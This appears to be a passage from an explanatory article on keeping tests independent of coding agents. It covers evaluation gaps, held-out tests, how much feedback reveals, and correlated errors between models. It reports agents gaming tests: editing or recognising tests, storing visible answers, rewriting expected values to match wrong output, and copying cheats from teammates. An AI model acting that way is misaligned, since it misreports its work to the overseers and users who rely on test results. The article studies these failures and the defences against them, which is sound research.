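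The new version of `make`, a tool that builds software from source files, passed all the tests agents had written, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The text viewer `less` passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests, even though it accepted eleven options and then ignored them. Some tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option did anything. The researchers found the gaps in `make` by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, and they needed about another week to fix them.

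A person can catch some of these problems, such as a test that expects the wrong price, by reviewing the tests before an agent writes code to match them. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes TDDev, a system for building web applications that shows the user its acceptance tests before coding begins. Each test lists a feature, the steps to try it and the result that should appear on the page. No agreed interface exists yet, so the tests describe the steps in words, and another agent later works out which buttons and fields to use. With sufficiently capable models, testing and repairing applications this way raised accuracy by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points over development without it. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of writing the tests first from that of the repairs.

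## What does the implementer learn from the tests?

Information can also leak from the tester to the implementer if the implementer can read or run the tests. Some of this information is useful. In the shop example, a test that expects an order of exactly 100 euros to cost 90 settles any doubt about the boundary. But if the implementer wrote its code to pass that test, passing it is poor evidence that the code correctly handles orders that no visible test covers.

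### A test that ends the work becomes a target

A coding agent usually works until every visible test passes, so any edit that makes a failing test pass counts as progress, even if it brings the program no closer to the specification. When a system earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading, researchers call it reward hacking.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents can be much more likely to special-case test inputs when they are told this stopping rule, that passing the visible tests means acceptance. The agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and each had a programming problem with one wrong expected value in its visible tests. Their instructions forbade special-casing the test inputs. When the instructions also stated the stopping rule, 30 of 68 agents special-cased the inputs anyway, compared with 4 of 68 when they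 did not. The stopping rule was not quite the only difference, because the first group worked alone and the second worked as members of a team whose shared record was still empty.

For a single program with many tests, Sion and April's evaluation gap becomes a difference between two pass rates:

evaluation gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

Suppose the shop's visible tests again cover orders of 50 and 150 euros, and its held-out tests cover 80, 99, 100, 200 and 300. The program that discounts only orders of exactly 150 passes both visible tests but only two of the five held-out ones, so its gap is 100% − 40%, or 60 points. The program that applies the discount only above 100 passes both visible tests and four held-out ones, so its gap is 20 points. A gap alone doesn't show whether the implementer fitted its code to the tests, as the first one did, or made an honest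 mistake, as the second did.

### Large programs that pass the visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 30 programming tasks. The reference solutions range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Implementers received a specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking one feature. The held-out tests, 93 on average, combine those features. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test may need all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, so a correct program passes both suites.

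The agents were Codex with gpt-5.2-codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. They passed nearly all of the visible tests but far fewer of the held-out ones. For Claude Code, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 points with each of the three strategies used to organise its repeated attempts. Large gaps were more common on large programs. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest still had one.

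Some individual programs show what can lie behind a gap. The figures are percentages of tests passed.

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that stored the answers to the visible tests | 97 | 0 | 97 |
| Genuine C compiler from the same run | 53 | 43 | 10 |
| Database whose features did not work together | 100 | 35 | 65 |
| C compiler developed without SpecBench's tests | 97.8 | 83.3 | 14.5 |

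The first program did not compile anything, but an automatic search kept it over the genuine compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests. Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Failures like the database's were much more common. The implementer built each feature separately, and the features worked alone but failed when a query needed several at once. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues do not consider these failures deliberate.

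The last row shows that a gap is not proof of a leak. Claude Opus 4.6 had written that compiler under human supervision for another project, so SpecBench's visible tests could not have influenced it. The compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs that some held-out tests require it to reject. Measuring how much of a gap comes from seeing the visible tests would require giving the same task to implementers who cannot see them, which SpecBench does not do.

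A random split avoids part of this problem. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark of reward hacking, withheld a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. Visible and held-out cases are then equally hard on average, so an implementer that ignored the visible tests would have an expected gap of zero. But ten cases give only a rough estimate for any one program, and a random split can't expose mistakes that none of the original cases cover.

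Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues tried to close the gap by also showing implementers some tests that combine features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points for one database, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and hardly changed on several other tasks. The extra tests seem to help when the implementer overlooked a feature it could have built correctly. They can't give it an ability it lacks, and they add more tests for it to fit its code to.

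### When a visible test is wrong

Sometimes the visible test is wrong, and the implementer has to choose between the test and the specification. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately creates this conflict in 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. The researchers made two versions of each task, one with a single expected value changed in the tests and one with an added test that contradicts an existing one. A correct program fails these tests, so a program that passes them all must have departed from the specification. The researchers call this cheating, although they acknowledge that in some cases the agent may have misunderstood the task.

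The instructions told agents to put the specification first, to stop and explain if a test conflicted with it, and not to edit the tests. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed test value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed test value. To pass, agents edited the tests, wrote code that recognised them, or interfered with how they compare results.

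The researchers then changed the agents' access to the SWE-bench tests:

- **Read and write access:** this was the normal setting, and it allowed every kind of cheating.
- **Read-only access:** agents could no longer succeed by editing tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly in that way. Agents could still fit their code to the tests, and they did about as well on the ordinary tasks as with full access.
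- **Hidden tests:** cheating fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

The result for hidden tests is partly built into the design, because an agent that doesn't know about a wrong expected value can hardly write code to satisfy it, whatever it would have done if it had known. Hiding the tests is useful to a team for the same reason, since it works without relying on the agent's good behaviour.

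Hiding the tests lowers performance on ordinary tasks because visible tests help an honest implementer notice its mistakes and settle details that the specification leaves open. Feedback involves a similar trade-off. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% with contradictory tests, but it also raised the success rate from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks with visible tests.

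Stricter instructions also reduced cheating, but not reliably. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by replacing a prompt to pass all the tests with one to stop and report any test that was inconsistent with the specification. On the SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt only lowered the rate from 66% to 54%. Giving agents a way to end the task and ask for human help worked better there. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A team should give the implementer a way to dispute tests, even if the tests are frozen, so that it has an alternative to fitting its code to them.

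On ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, whereas on SpecBench stronger models had smaller gaps. The two benchmarks measure different things. A SpecBench gap mostly comes from failing to build a complete program, which stronger models do less often. A high cheating rate on ImpossibleBench requires an agent that is both able and willing to satisfy a wrong test.

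Newer models have rarely cheated on the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench, which is the easier part. Vaid found that on problems from this part, gpt-5.6-luna, working alone, broke the rule 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, never did. But in 2025 GPT-5 had already cheated on only 2.9% of similar tasks, while cheating on 76% of those in the SWE-bench part, so the newer results don't show how current models would behave on the SWE-bench part. The two studies also used different instructions and selections of problems, so their rates are not directly comparable.

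### How much a failure report reveals

A team can hide the test files and still tell the implementer how its program did on the tests. The implementer needs some feedback to fix its mistakes, but each report also reveals something about the hidden tests. The table shows how much these reports could reveal about 20 hidden tests over three rounds of feedback.

| Report | Example | Most it can convey in three rounds |
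|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | "Verification failed" | 3 bits |
| Number of failures | "2 of 20 tests failed" | 13 bits |
| Result of each test, under a neutral label | "Tests 7 and 12 failed" | 60 bits |
| Counterexample | "An order of 200 should cost 180, but the program returned 200" | An input and its expected value each time |
| Test code | The whole test file | Every input and expected value |

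A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Twenty tests can pass or fail in 2²⁰ combinations, so one round carries at most 20 bits and three rounds at most 60. The actual amount is usually smaller, because many results can be predicted from the previous round. If only the number of failures is reported, there are 21 possible results, from 0 to 20, so each round carries at most about 4.4 bits.

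The 60-bit limit applies only if the labels are meaningless. A test named `test_order_of_200_costs_180` reveals an input and its expected value whenever a report includes its name. The documentation for Sigil's *Dark Factory*, a checking tool, describes a feedback generator that can read only the identifiers and results of held-out scenarios. That restriction is sensible, but the identifiers must reveal nothing about the scenarios' content.

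A counterexample is much easier to act on, but it is also much easier to satisfy with a special case. Suppose the implementer's program discounts only orders of 150, and the implementer learns that an order of 200 should cost 180. The implementer may work out the general rule or add a second special case for 200. The test at 200 passes either way, so the team needs another input, such as 300, to tell which it did.

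Even the least revealing test report can help the implementer. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, built from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request built on the code left by earlier ones, and hidden tests checked every step. Without feedback, the models completed an average of 51% of the chains. When they received the message "verification failed" after each failed request and had one chance to repair the code, they completed 59%. However, the repairs also increased the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

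A single rejection reveals almost nothing about the hidden tests, so it probably helps mostly by making the implementer check its work again. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their mistakes after one rejection and 54% to 59% after eight, with little improvement after the fourth. Naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rejections that didn't name them.

Vague feedback also does less damage when it is wrong. A bare rejection doesn't include an expected value, so the implementer can't copy a wrong one from it. Cuadron and Gupta rejected some correct submissions at random, and about 98% of them still passed after the unnecessary repair. In SecGent, by contrast, an error message from a wrong test led the coding agent to break a correct program.

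### Why held-out tests wear out

Once the implementer has changed its code in response to a held-out test, that test no longer provides fully independent evidence. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied the equivalent problem in statistics in *The Reusable Holdout*. An analyst who repeatedly checks ideas against the same held-out data, using each answer to choose the next idea, gradually overfits to that data. They propose limiting what each check reveals, partly by adding random noise to the answers.

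Choosing programs by their test scores can make those scores misleading, even if the implementer never sees a result. Suppose an orchestrator collects 50 programs, each with a 70% chance of passing any given test, and keeps the one that passes the most of 20 held-out tests. If all the results are independent, there is an 84% chance that the winner passes at least 18 tests. That is a score of at least 90%, but the program would pass only about 70% of new tests, because it was selected mostly for luck.

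A standard calculation shows how the need for held-out tests grows with the amount of feedback. Treat the *n* held-out tests as a random sample of all the tests someone might write. A team wants at most a 5% chance that the sample overstates the program's true pass rate by more than 10 percentage points. If the implementer gets no feedback, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of random samples, guarantees this with 150 tests. With *b* bits of feedback, the implementer could arrive at any of 2ᵇ programs, and the guarantee has to cover all of them:

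2ᵇ × e^(−2n × 0.1²) ≤ 0.05

Three overall verdicts make *b* equal to 3, which raises the number of tests required from 150 to 254. If the implementer instead learns the result of every test in each of three rounds, *b* is 3*n*. The left side then grows as the team adds tests, so adding tests never meets the requirement. The calculation can therefore no longer rule out that the implementer will fit its code to the tests, though it may not do so.

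A team can therefore use one set of hidden tests for feedback and keep another for the final decision. Once the results of a test in the second set have influenced the code, the team should replace that test, but can still use it as a visible regression test.

### Where teams keep held-out tests

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026), which is unrelated to the earlier TDAD paper on test-driven instructions, describes a process with a strict barrier. The process produces a prompt for an agent, such as one that handles customer service, rather than an ordinary program. One coding agent turns a specification into visible and hidden tests, and another revises the prompt until the visible tests pass. The hidden tests make up 30% to 60% of the total and include rephrased requests and boundary cases, such as an order exactly at the refund limit.

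The second agent works in a container that holds only the visible tests, which it can read but not change. The hidden tests are in a separate storage volume that Rehan never connects to that container. A different container runs them after the agent finishes. Rehan notes that one model can fill all the roles, but only in separate sessions with restricted file access, because a single session would expose the hidden tests.

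Rehan ran the process three times on each of two versions of four specifications. On the first versions, 11 of 12 runs passed all their visible tests, and those 11 passed an average of 97.3% of the hidden tests. On the second versions, which added or changed requirements, only 7 of 12 runs passed all their visible tests, and those 7 passed an average of 77.7% of the hidden tests. Rehan did not run the process without the barrier, so the results don't show how much the barrier helped. The same agent writes both sets of tests, so if it misreads the specification, the hidden tests can repeat the mistake.

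In everyday use, Rehan moves any hidden test that fails into the visible set and starts another round of revisions. The agent can then fix the failure, but the hidden set loses the tests that found problems. A team that works this way has to keep writing new hidden tests.

A team at the software company StrongDM has agents write all the code, and no person reviews it. In McCarthy (2026), *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, the company's co-founder reports that agents soon took shortcuts to pass narrowly written tests. Agents could also rewrite tests stored with the code to match the program. The team now uses scenarios, which describe what a user wants to do from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the codebase, and McCarthy compares them to the held-out data used in training models. A language model judges what fraction of the software's attempts at the scenarios would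 probably satisfy the user. McCarthy gives no figures for visible and held-out results, so the account does not show what effect the practice has.

Storing the tests elsewhere is not always enough, because they still have to run on the implementer's program. If the expected answers are in the same environment, the program may be able to read them during the tests. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sending only the test inputs into that environment and comparing the outputs with the expected answers outside it.

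### Cheats that spread through shared work

Implementers can also learn from each other how to pass a test. In Vaid's main experiments, agents shared a record of their teammates' code and whether it had passed the visible tests. Of the gpt-5.6-luna agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 was again an exception and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

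*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports that cheats spread in a similar way through shared code, memory and written plans. Some models that rarely copied a cheat on their first attempt did so more often after receiving feedback about failed tests. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a separate case in which a cheat spread from one agent to others through a shared library of accepted mathematical proofs.

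The effect does not always appear. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. No run copied the cheat or removed it. Mawer concludes that the danger comes from a team's rules for accepting work, not from the code in the repository. The choice of model may also explain the result, given how Claude Opus 5.5 behaved in Vaid's experiments. Vaid likewise recommends changing the acceptance rule, so that a shared record marks code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

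## Is a fresh context enough, or does the tester need a different model?

Even if no information leaks between them, the tester and the implementer can misread the same passage, and they often run on the same model. A fresh context keeps the implementer's conversation away from the tester, provided the tool starts the tester without that history, but it doesn't change how the model reads an unclear sentence. A different model might read it differently. How much that would help depends on how often authors who work separately make the same mistakes, which engineers began measuring long before coding agents existed.

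### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, a method for critical systems, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. This works best if the versions rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a Pascal program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. After each program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

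The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot 180. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred at both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. The researchers didn't blame the specification either, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. One explanation they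 offer is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

Like these programmers, a tester has to work out the right output from the same specification, but only for the inputs it chooses.

### How uneven difficulty produces shared mistakes

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained mathematically why separate programs fail together. They define a function θ(x), the share of a population of programmers whose programs would fail on input x. The same idea works for agents and requirements. Let θ(r) be the probability that an agent misreads requirement r. If two agents read it separately, the probability that both misread it is θ(r)². Averaged over all requirements, this gives

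Pr(both misread) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E is the average over the requirements, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between them. Multiplying the two agents' average error rates gives only the first term, (E[θ])². This leaves out the variance, which is zero only if every requirement is equally hard.

Suppose half of the requirements are easy and half are hard, and the tester and implementer each have a 2% chance of misreading an easy one and a 38% chance of misreading a hard one. Each agent misreads 20% of the requirements on average, so if their errors were unrelated, both would misread the same requirement 4% of the time (0.20 × 0.20). They actually do so about 7.2% of the time ((0.02² + 0.38²) / 2). If the implementer has misread a requirement, the chance that the tester has misread it too is 36%, not 20%, because the implementer's error means the requirement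 is probably hard.

A leak makes shared errors more common. If the tester in this invented example copies half of the implementer's misreadings and otherwise reads the requirement for itself, both are wrong in 13.6% of cases. A perfect information barrier lowers that to 7.2%, and no barrier can lower it further.

A different model could lower the probability that both agents misread a requirement, because it has its own θ. If it misread every requirement with probability 0.20, the probability that both were wrong would be 0.04. If it found the implementer's easy half hard and the hard half easy, that probability would be below 0.01. But if it struggled with the same requirements as the implementer's model, the probability would stay at 0.072.

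Two misreadings also have to match before they can hide a bug. If the shop's implementer applies the discount only above 100 euros and the tester thinks it starts at 200, a test at 150 fails and somebody looks at the specification. So 0.072 is an upper limit on hidden mistakes, and the real figure depends on how often two agents that misread a requirement do so in the same way.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

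Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with agents, using the original specification, five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they asked for, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those then made no mistakes in a million tests. Among the other 21, two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle is sometimes enough.

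Four of the five tools ran only their own vendors' models, and the fifth, OpenCode, ran Qwen and Google's Gemma models. Programs from different tools therefore usually came from different vendors' models. When two programs were both faulty, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same tool and 55% of pairs from different tools. The programs still differed enough for voting to help. When three versions voted, the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 to 131.

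*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit from mixing models. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems, and the researchers simulated votes among three solutions. When one model had written all three, voting achieved 27% of the improvement expected if the solutions failed independently, compared with 44% when at least two models had contributed.

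Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and these are often the cases where a tester most needs to be right. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. This suggests that a team can't get a second opinion just by giving the same model a new role description. Even the most reliable pair of different models did slightly worse than the better of the two alone (97% against 98%).

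Studies outside programming also find that models' errors overlap a lot. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of older models from three providers had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A test's expected value can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so matching errors are probably less common in tests, though both agents can still make the same obvious misreading, such as "above 100".

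It is unclear whether better models will make more varied errors. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which studied answers to questions rather than code, found that more accurate models made more similar errors.

A second model's own accuracy matters as well. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the probability that two models are both wrong as

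Pr(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.20, both are wrong 7.2% of the time, as in the example above. Switching to a tester model that halves the correlation to 0.10 lowers shared errors to 5.6% if the new model also errs 20% of the time, but raises them to 7.8% if it errs 30% of the time. The break-even error rate for the new model is about 27%.

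Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether statements were true. They read the judgments from the models' internal activity with simple classifiers called probes. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a team would learn much more from testing a particular pair than from knowing that two companies made the models. Judging a fixed statement is simpler than writing a test, so these percentages don't carry over directly.

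### A fresh tester against the implementer's own tests

Sion and April compared a fresh context with a different model in an experiment on software tests. Their process has five rules:

- The implementer's own tests never count as evidence by themselves.
- The implementer doesn't see the tester's tests. It receives only counterexamples that it can reproduce.
- The tester writes and freezes its first tests before it sees the code.
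- The tester demonstrates faults but does not repair them, since it would then become a second implementer.
- The final report lists what nobody has verified, and a person decides whether to release the software.

The tester works in two phases. In the specification phase, it has only the specification and the name of the class or function to test. In the code phase, it can read the implementer's program and add tests, but can't change the earlier ones. It also receives up to six mutants that its tests have missed, so it can write tests to catch them.

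Sion and April tried this on three small Python services, each with ten requirements. They wrote the document and payment service themselves. Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote a room-booking service and Qwen 3.7-Plus an equipment-loan service, and neither model had any other part in the experiment. The services had 14, 17 and 15 seeded faults, 46 in total. Each fault was a small edit to a correct reference program, and the hidden tests caught it but the visible tests did not.

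In every run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 first wrote a program and its own tests, with up to five rounds of corrections. All the conditions started from that program. The tester was either Sonnet 5.5 in a fresh context or GPT-5.5. Each service had five runs.

| Who wrote the tests | Seeded faults detected | False oracles | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementer | 85.1% | 0.6% | none |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5, specification phase only | 90.6% | 1.9% | 67,000 |
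| Fresh Sonnet 5.5, code phase only | 93.7% | 1.0% | 76,000 |
| Fresh Sonnet 5.5, both phases | 95.4% | 0.7% | 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 85.1% | 2.3% | 70,000 |

Before the main runs, Sion and April registered two hypotheses, one of which was that a fresh tester using both phases would detect more faults than the implementer's own tests. For each fault, they compared how often the two sets of tests caught it over the five runs. The fresh tester did better on 11 faults, the implementer did better on one, and they tied on 34 (p = 0.006 after correction for testing two hypotheses). On the two services that other models had written, the fresh tester did better on seven faults and the implementer on none, but all seven faults came from the booking service. In the loan service, the implementer and every Sonnet tester caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

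The difference came from faults in combinations the implementer had programmed correctly but not tested. For example, the payment service uses idempotency keys, labels that let it recognise a repeated request and avoid charging twice. The keys should belong to the user, because if they belong to a login session, a customer who logs in again and retries a payment may be charged twice. The implementer's tests never caught this fault or a similar one involving page markers, while the fresh tester with both phases caught them in 6 of 10 cases.

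The other registered hypothesis was that Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5 would differ as testers, in either direction. Sonnet did better on 13 faults, GPT-5.5 on none, and 33 were ties (p = 0.0005 after correction). GPT-5.5, the tester from another provider, only matched the implementer's own tests, at 85.1%.

### What the phases contributed

When the fresh Sonnet tester used both phases, only the specification-phase tests caught the fault in 27 cases, only the code-phase tests did in 7, and both did in 186. Sion and April conclude that the specification phase contributes most of the fault detection. The order of the phases may explain part of this difference, because the tester could see its specification-phase tests during the code phase and had little reason to repeat them. Testers that used only the code phase detected slightly more faults than those that used only the specification phase.

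That result is compatible with Konstantinou and colleagues' finding that testers missed more faults after seeing the code, because those testers saw faulty code and Sion and April's saw correct code. Huang and colleagues also found that correct code can help a tester. Sion and April's seeded faults were in separate copies of the reference program that their testers never read, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a tester sees the faulty program.

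The specification phase also exposed unclear requirements. Testers raised at least one open question in 91% of the runs with this phase. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents service. The Sonnet testers that began with the specification often raised two of them, including whether an empty idempotency key is valid. The implementer, the tester with only the code phase, and GPT-5.5 never raised either. If the owner of the specification answers such a question before anyone writes code, the answer can prevent a shared misreading.

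### A faulty test runner

Sion and April's own software caused most of the apparent false oracles. It called every test function without arguments, so tests that needed arguments failed on every program, including the correct reference. These made up 282 of the 323 tester-written tests that had seemed invalid. When the implementer received the resulting counterexamples, it pointed out that the calls lacked arguments and left its program unchanged, which helped reveal the problem.

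Because of this defect, 7% to 11% of the testers' tests seemed invalid, but only 0.7% to 2.3% were actually false oracles. Most of those required behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that the system can't encode. When Sion and April ran the affected tests properly, the fresh tester did better than the implementer on 11 faults and worse on none, and better than GPT-5.5 on 10 and worse on none.

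Even a low rate of false oracles can be a problem if a program must pass every test before release, because one wrong test is enough to block a correct program. Under that rule, the two-phase Sonnet suite would have done so in 14 of 15 runs as first measured, and in 8 of 15 with the test runner repaired.

### Why this result doesn't settle the choice of model

The implementer's final program was correct in all 15 runs. The implementer had not misread anything that the hidden tests checked, so a tester had no misreading to share. The experiment measured whether a tester thinks of cases that the implementer forgot to test. A different model's main advantage, if it has one, would be to read an unclear requirement differently, and these runs barely tested that.

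The comparison also involves only one pair of models. GPT-5.5 may have done worse because it was a weaker tester for these services, not because it came from another provider. It used 70,000 tokens per run compared with Sonnet's 126,000, so it may have put less work into its tests, although providers count tokens differently. A fair test of diversity would need several models that detect about the same number of faults when working alone.

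Even the favourable result for the fresh context has a competing explanation. The fresh tester was making a second attempt at the tests, worked only on testing, and had a list of mutants to catch, while the implementer wrote its suite as a by-product of writing the program. With another 126,000 tokens to improve its tests in the original conversation, the implementer might have caught some of the same faults. Sion and April did not include that condition, so their result supports adding a separate tester but doesn't show how much of the gain came from the fresh context.

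### Runs in which the code was wrong

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied tasks on which agents do make mistakes. They extended FEM-Bench, a benchmark of finite element programs, which divide a structure into small pieces to calculate how it bends, stretches or vibrates. Six models each worked as a single agent in two coding tools, with five attempts per tool at each of 17 tasks. Each agent tested its own code before submitting it, but in 249 of the 1,020 runs the submitted program failed an independent evaluation.

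The researchers looked for the reasons why the agents' own checks had missed these errors. A run could have more than one.

| Problem with the agent's checks | Example | Share of the 249 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of cases | Tests used only a perfect cube, and the program failed on distorted shapes | 73.1% |
| Checks too general | The agent checked that a matrix was symmetric and took this as proof that the method was right | 70.3% |
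| Error shared by code and tests | The agent misread a material property and used the wrong meaning in both | 28.5% |
| Test adjusted to fit the code | The agent replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output | 12.0% |
| Code changed after the last test | The agent edited a formula and submitted it untested | 6.0% |
| Limits too loose | A program that always returned zero would have passed | 4.4% |

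Shared errors occurred in 71 runs, or about 7% of all 1,020. Their share of the failures ranged from 16% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43% for Kimi K3. The labels involve some judgment. Three models classified every run and disagreed about at least one label in 145 of the 249, so a fourth model decided those cases.

These agents wrote code and tests in one context. The 28.5% figure shows that shared errors are a real problem in that arrangement, but it doesn't measure how many would remain with a separate tester. Some may have come from the agent's earlier reasoning, which a fresh context would remove, while others may have come from a sentence that the model would misread every time.

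### A coder and a tester from different companies

After seeing these failures, Hamdi and colleagues tried a coder and a tester with separate conversation histories. Both received the specification. The coder could run its own program up to three times before it had to send a version to the tester. The tester wrote its tests from the specification and received a compiled copy it could run, but not the source code. It kept its tests for later versions, though it could change or remove them. Only the tester could approve the final submission, so the coder couldn't make untested changes at the last minute.

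The coder got the names of the failing tests and a written explanation from the tester, which could include suspected causes and suggested corrections. It didn't get the test files or the full logs. Sion and April's testers were allowed to pass on less than this.

In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program for a rubber-like material, and GPT-6 Astra tested it. Fable's first version matched a known solution almost perfectly for a simple, uniform stretch. Astra tried other loads and shapes and found seven failures in 15 tests. Fable corrected the program, but four tests still failed. Astra then shifted the whole boundary by the same amount, which should move every point equally, but one interior point ended up in the wrong place. This result helped Fable find an incorrect derivative in the program, and the third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the independent evaluation. Astra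 could detect the error from a basic fact about physics, without knowing how Fable had written the program.

Hamdi and colleagues report the probability that three attempts at a task all succeed. They estimate it from the five attempts as the share of possible groups of three in which every attempt succeeded. If three of the five succeed, only one of the ten groups consists entirely of successes, so the estimate is 10%.

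| Arrangement | All three attempts succeed |
|---|---|
| Astra as coder, Fable as tester | 88.8% |
| Fable as coder, Astra as tester | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, in OpenHands | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, in SimpleAgent | 77.1% |
| Fable, one answer without running code | 79.4% |
| Astra, one answer without running code | 68.8% |

The pairs had the best results in the study, but nobody ran Fable or Astra as a single agent with the same tools. The 78.8% and 77.1% are Opus 5's scores, and the figures for Fable and Astra alone come from a setting where they could not run or revise anything. Being able to run and revise its work was alone enough to raise Opus 5 from 65.9% to 77.1% in SimpleAgent, the tool that the researchers adapted for the pairs. This ability probably also explains some of Astra's 20-point improvement with Fable as its tester.

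The pairs also used two strong models on each task and extra computation for the tester. The recorded cost of the Astra and Fable pair was $65.72, compared with $38.54 for Opus 5 in SimpleAgent and $74.15 in OpenHands, although the models' prices differ. Most importantly, no version let the tester read the source code or the coder's conversation, and none ran both agents on the same model. The benefit could therefore come from the barrier, the second model, the additional testing or the tester's control over submission.

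The barrier was imperfect because a compiled file can reveal much of the source and the tester could rewrite old tests to match what the program returned.

### Where the pairs still failed

The Astra and Fable pair failed attempts at only two of the 17 tasks. One asked for the shape functions of a triangular plate element, which describe how the element can bend. In the single-answer setting, 15 models together had solved it in only four of 75 attempts, and each pair solved it in one of five. The other was the hardest version of a plate-bending problem, for which the agents received no ready-made helper functions.

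On the plate-bending problem, a tester from another company made no visible difference. Fable solved it in none of five attempts on its own and in none with Astra as tester. Astra solved it in three of five attempts on its own and in three with Fable as tester. In each failed attempt the tester approved a wrong program, even when the tester was Astra, which could often solve the problem itself. The numbers are small, but they fit Eckhardt and Lee's model, which predicts that failures concentrate where the task is hard for both agents.

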